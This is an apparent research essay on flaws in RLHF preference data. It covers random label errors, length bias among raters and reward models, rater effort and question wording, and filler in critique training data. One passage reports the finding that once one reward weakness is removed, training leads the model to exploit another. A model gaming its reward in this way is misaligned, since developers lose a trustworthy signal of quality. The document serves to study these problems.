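In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much random error reward models can tolerate. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained two small models on it.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
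| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Guessing on half the items has the same effect as reversing a quarter of a careful rater's labels, which on these figures would lower the model's accuracy by three or four points. The true drop is probably larger, because the labels Wu used to test the models also contain errors. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a measured drop of 4.5 points would correspond to a true drop of 9.

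*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, whose pairs have clearer answers. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and to 75.7% when half were. Raters who answered at random half the time would therefore lower accuracy by almost nine points. Shifting the ratings systematically did less harm, presumably because it mostly changed how strong the preferences looked rather than which response won.

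Wu emphasizes a different measure, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. This is less serious than it sounds, because a developer could compensate for a uniform shrinkage in scores by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that shrinking all the scores has the same effect on training as strengthening that penalty.

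Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each damaged reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, and scored the picks with an undamaged one. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. But every damaged model's scores for its picks still rose as the number of responses to pick from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would think that everything was working.

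The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. In Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' finding that reward models improve when developers discard close pairs, since reversing those labels shouldn't do so much harm if discarding the pairs helps. Careless raters should do less harm than Wu's reversal did, because someone who guesses on a close pair is still right half the time.

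Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, while Wu infers 10–15% from a 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and the raters. If the two groups made mistakes independently and equally often, that rate would imply that about 25% of labels were wrong. Honest disagreement counts as error in all three figures, so they are poor measures of carelessness.

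The last column of Wu's table shows that random errors can also make a systematic problem worse. As labels got noisier, scores depended more on length, probably because length is easier to learn than accuracy. The correlation between score and length fell at 50% noise only because the scores bunched together near zero. The ranking of the responses still followed length more closely there than at any other noise level.

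### When raters share a shortcut

Suppose half-effort raters choose the longer response when they don't read, instead of flipping a coin, and the longer response is better on 60% of items. The table compares panels of these raters with panels of guessers.

| Raters per item | Guessers are right | Length-followers are right | Length-followers are right when the longer response is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
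| 1 | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 72% | 72% | 35% |
| 7 | 80% | 71% | 29% |
| 25 | 94% | 66% | 15% |

A rater who favors longer responses is more accurate than one who guesses, so a buyer who tested raters individually on typical items would prefer the one who favors length. But on items where the longer response is worse, adding more raters who favor length makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With enough of them, the panel always picks the longer response and is right 60% of the time overall.

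Pooling these raters' labels doesn't help either, because only 40% of them would pick the short, correct answer on items like the Everest comparison. To fit those labels, the reward model has to score the long, wrong answer about 0.4 higher, and training then makes long, wrong answers more likely. No number of these raters can replace a careful one on such items, so the seven-to-one ratio no longer applies.

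### Length in preference labels and reward models

Early studies found a modest preference for length in people's labels and a much stronger one in the models trained on them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined WebGPT, a dataset in which people chose between long answers to questions. Always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the labels, only slightly better than chance, but the correlation between length and the trained reward model's scores was 0.72.

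Training a language model with those scores increased the average length of its answers from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. A model trained only to aim for a target length beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the full reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may themselves be biased toward long answers.

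Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn length from a small number of easy examples and do poorly on the rest. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The reward model seems to have learned little besides length from those labels. Lin and colleagues' filter keeps the pairs that are clearest according to an initial reward model, so if that model relies on length, the filter could select for length too.

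More recent evidence on whether human labels favor longer answers is mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people favored longer answers slightly more than language models did. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that people's ratings did not rise with length.

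Current reward models don't all favor length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five of them choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths problems. The correct answer was either short, averaging 171 words, or wordy, averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but often picked it when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was long, so their developers seem to have overcorrected.

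Correcting for length after collecting the labels can also cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for each extra token. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers argue that once the developer removes one weakness in the reward, training will lead the model to exploit another.

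### Carelessness or a taste for detail

Raters may prefer longer responses because they haven't read them or because the responses contain more of what the raters want. Only the first is a reason to change how the buyer pays raters.

Experts favor length too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers compare legal documents written by a language model at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the better document 66.9% of the time, but the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers then rewrote the worse document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and collected 300 more judgments. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance.

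Yang and colleagues don't call all of this bias, because a good legal document often covers more exceptions and arguments. But they acknowledge that lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took under two minutes, which is little time to compare two pieces of legal work.

Other evidence suggests that raters read selectively but don't ignore the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that they often skip the end of a response, especially one they reject. In *ResponseRank* (2025), the median correlation between how long a rater took and the length of the text was 0.47, which suggests that most raters were reading at least part of it.

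People who have reason to be careful don't seem to like padding for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness. Most of their raters earned $15 an hour, judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice. The correlation between a feature and the raters' choices averaged −0.12 across five features, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. But the padding may have been unusually obvious in these pairs, and the study had no group of less careful raters for comparison.

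Asking raters why they chose the longer response wouldn't reliably reveal their reasons. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two chatbot responses, and the software sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. About a fifth of the justifications drew on the content of the rejected response.

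A better test would vary rater effort and response content separately. Researchers could take good short answers and make two longer versions of each, one with useful extra facts and one that repeats itself. They would encourage a randomly chosen half of the raters to be careful, for example by paying bonuses for correct answers to gold questions in which the longer response is wrong. If these raters chose the repetitive version less often than the others did but the informative version just as often, carelessness would explain the preference for padding. If both groups chose the repetitive version equally often, carelessness would probably not be the cause.

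Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 comparisons in each group, or somewhat more if each rater made many of them. At 25 cents a comparison, the two groups would cost less than $800 before bonuses, which is cheap for a question that affects so much training data.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Raters who misread the criteria also make systematic errors, even when they are careful. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences about the movements of a simulated robot hand contradicted the official reward 60% of the time in one dataset. Random choices would contradict it only 50% of the time, so some raters may have been judging by another standard. Paying for more labels of this kind would make the model worse.

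In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change the standard people use to compare options without changing their pay. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

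A developer can interpret those preferences in at least two ways. Raters may prefer the path that collected more points, or the path with better decisions, even if those decisions haven't led to more points yet. Raters using the first standard might prefer a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, even though driving away is a worse decision by the second. If the developer assumes one standard and raters use the other, the reward model learns the wrong preferences even from careful labels.

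In one experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. For both quantities, this brought people's preferences significantly closer to the intended standard. In another experiment, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both new questions moved preferences slightly in the intended direction, but only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was statistically significant.

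The rewards learned from the reworded questions also led to near-perfect play more often. Training people gave less consistent results. Teaching them to judge decisions improved the learned reward, but teaching them to count points made it worse, even though they followed the rule. When people learned a standard in one game and applied it in another, the simpler points rule carried over but the decision rule did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate the decision rule had tired people out.

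These experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the participants knew the correct scoring rules, unlike raters of chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two standards mostly coincide when a rater judges a single response, as in most language model training. They expect the method to be more useful for longer tasks, such as rating an AI agent's work partway through.

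Still, changing a question costs almost nothing, and "Which response is better?" leaves raters to decide what "better" means. A buyer worried about length could ask "Which response would you rather receive if you had to check every claim in it?" and compare the resulting labels with those from the usual question. A pilot is important because rewording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question significantly moved people towards a different standard from the one the researchers intended.

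### How a model learns to pad its critiques

Padding in critiques affects a model more directly than bias in preference labels does. Developers usually train a model to write critiques by adjusting it to make each next word in human examples more likely. Every word gets about the same weight, so if 36 words of a 50-word critique are filler, about 72% of the training on that critique teaches the model to produce filler.

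Filler is also easier to learn, because a phrase like "well organized and friendly" would fit thousands of responses, and the model can predict it from how critiques usually sound. To predict "70 °C" in a critique of the Everest answer, the model has to detect that the answer's temperature is wrong.

A model can pad more than the people it imitates. Suppose 20% of critiques continue with "It is well organized", while the other 80% continue with hundreds of different specific remarks, each rare. A model that always chooses the most likely continuation would write "It is well organized" nearly every time. Choosing continuations in proportion to their probability would only lower the rate to about 20%, the same as in the human critiques.

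Nobody seems to have measured how much padding a model picks up from critiques written under a minimum length. HelpSteer3's critiques would suit such a test because its raters had to write at least 50 words. Researchers could remove the filler from a copy of the dataset, train one model on each version, and ask both models to critique responses with planted errors. If both found the same number of errors, the padding would mainly waste readers' time. If the model trained on the shorter critiques found more, the minimum length would also have made the other model a worse critic.
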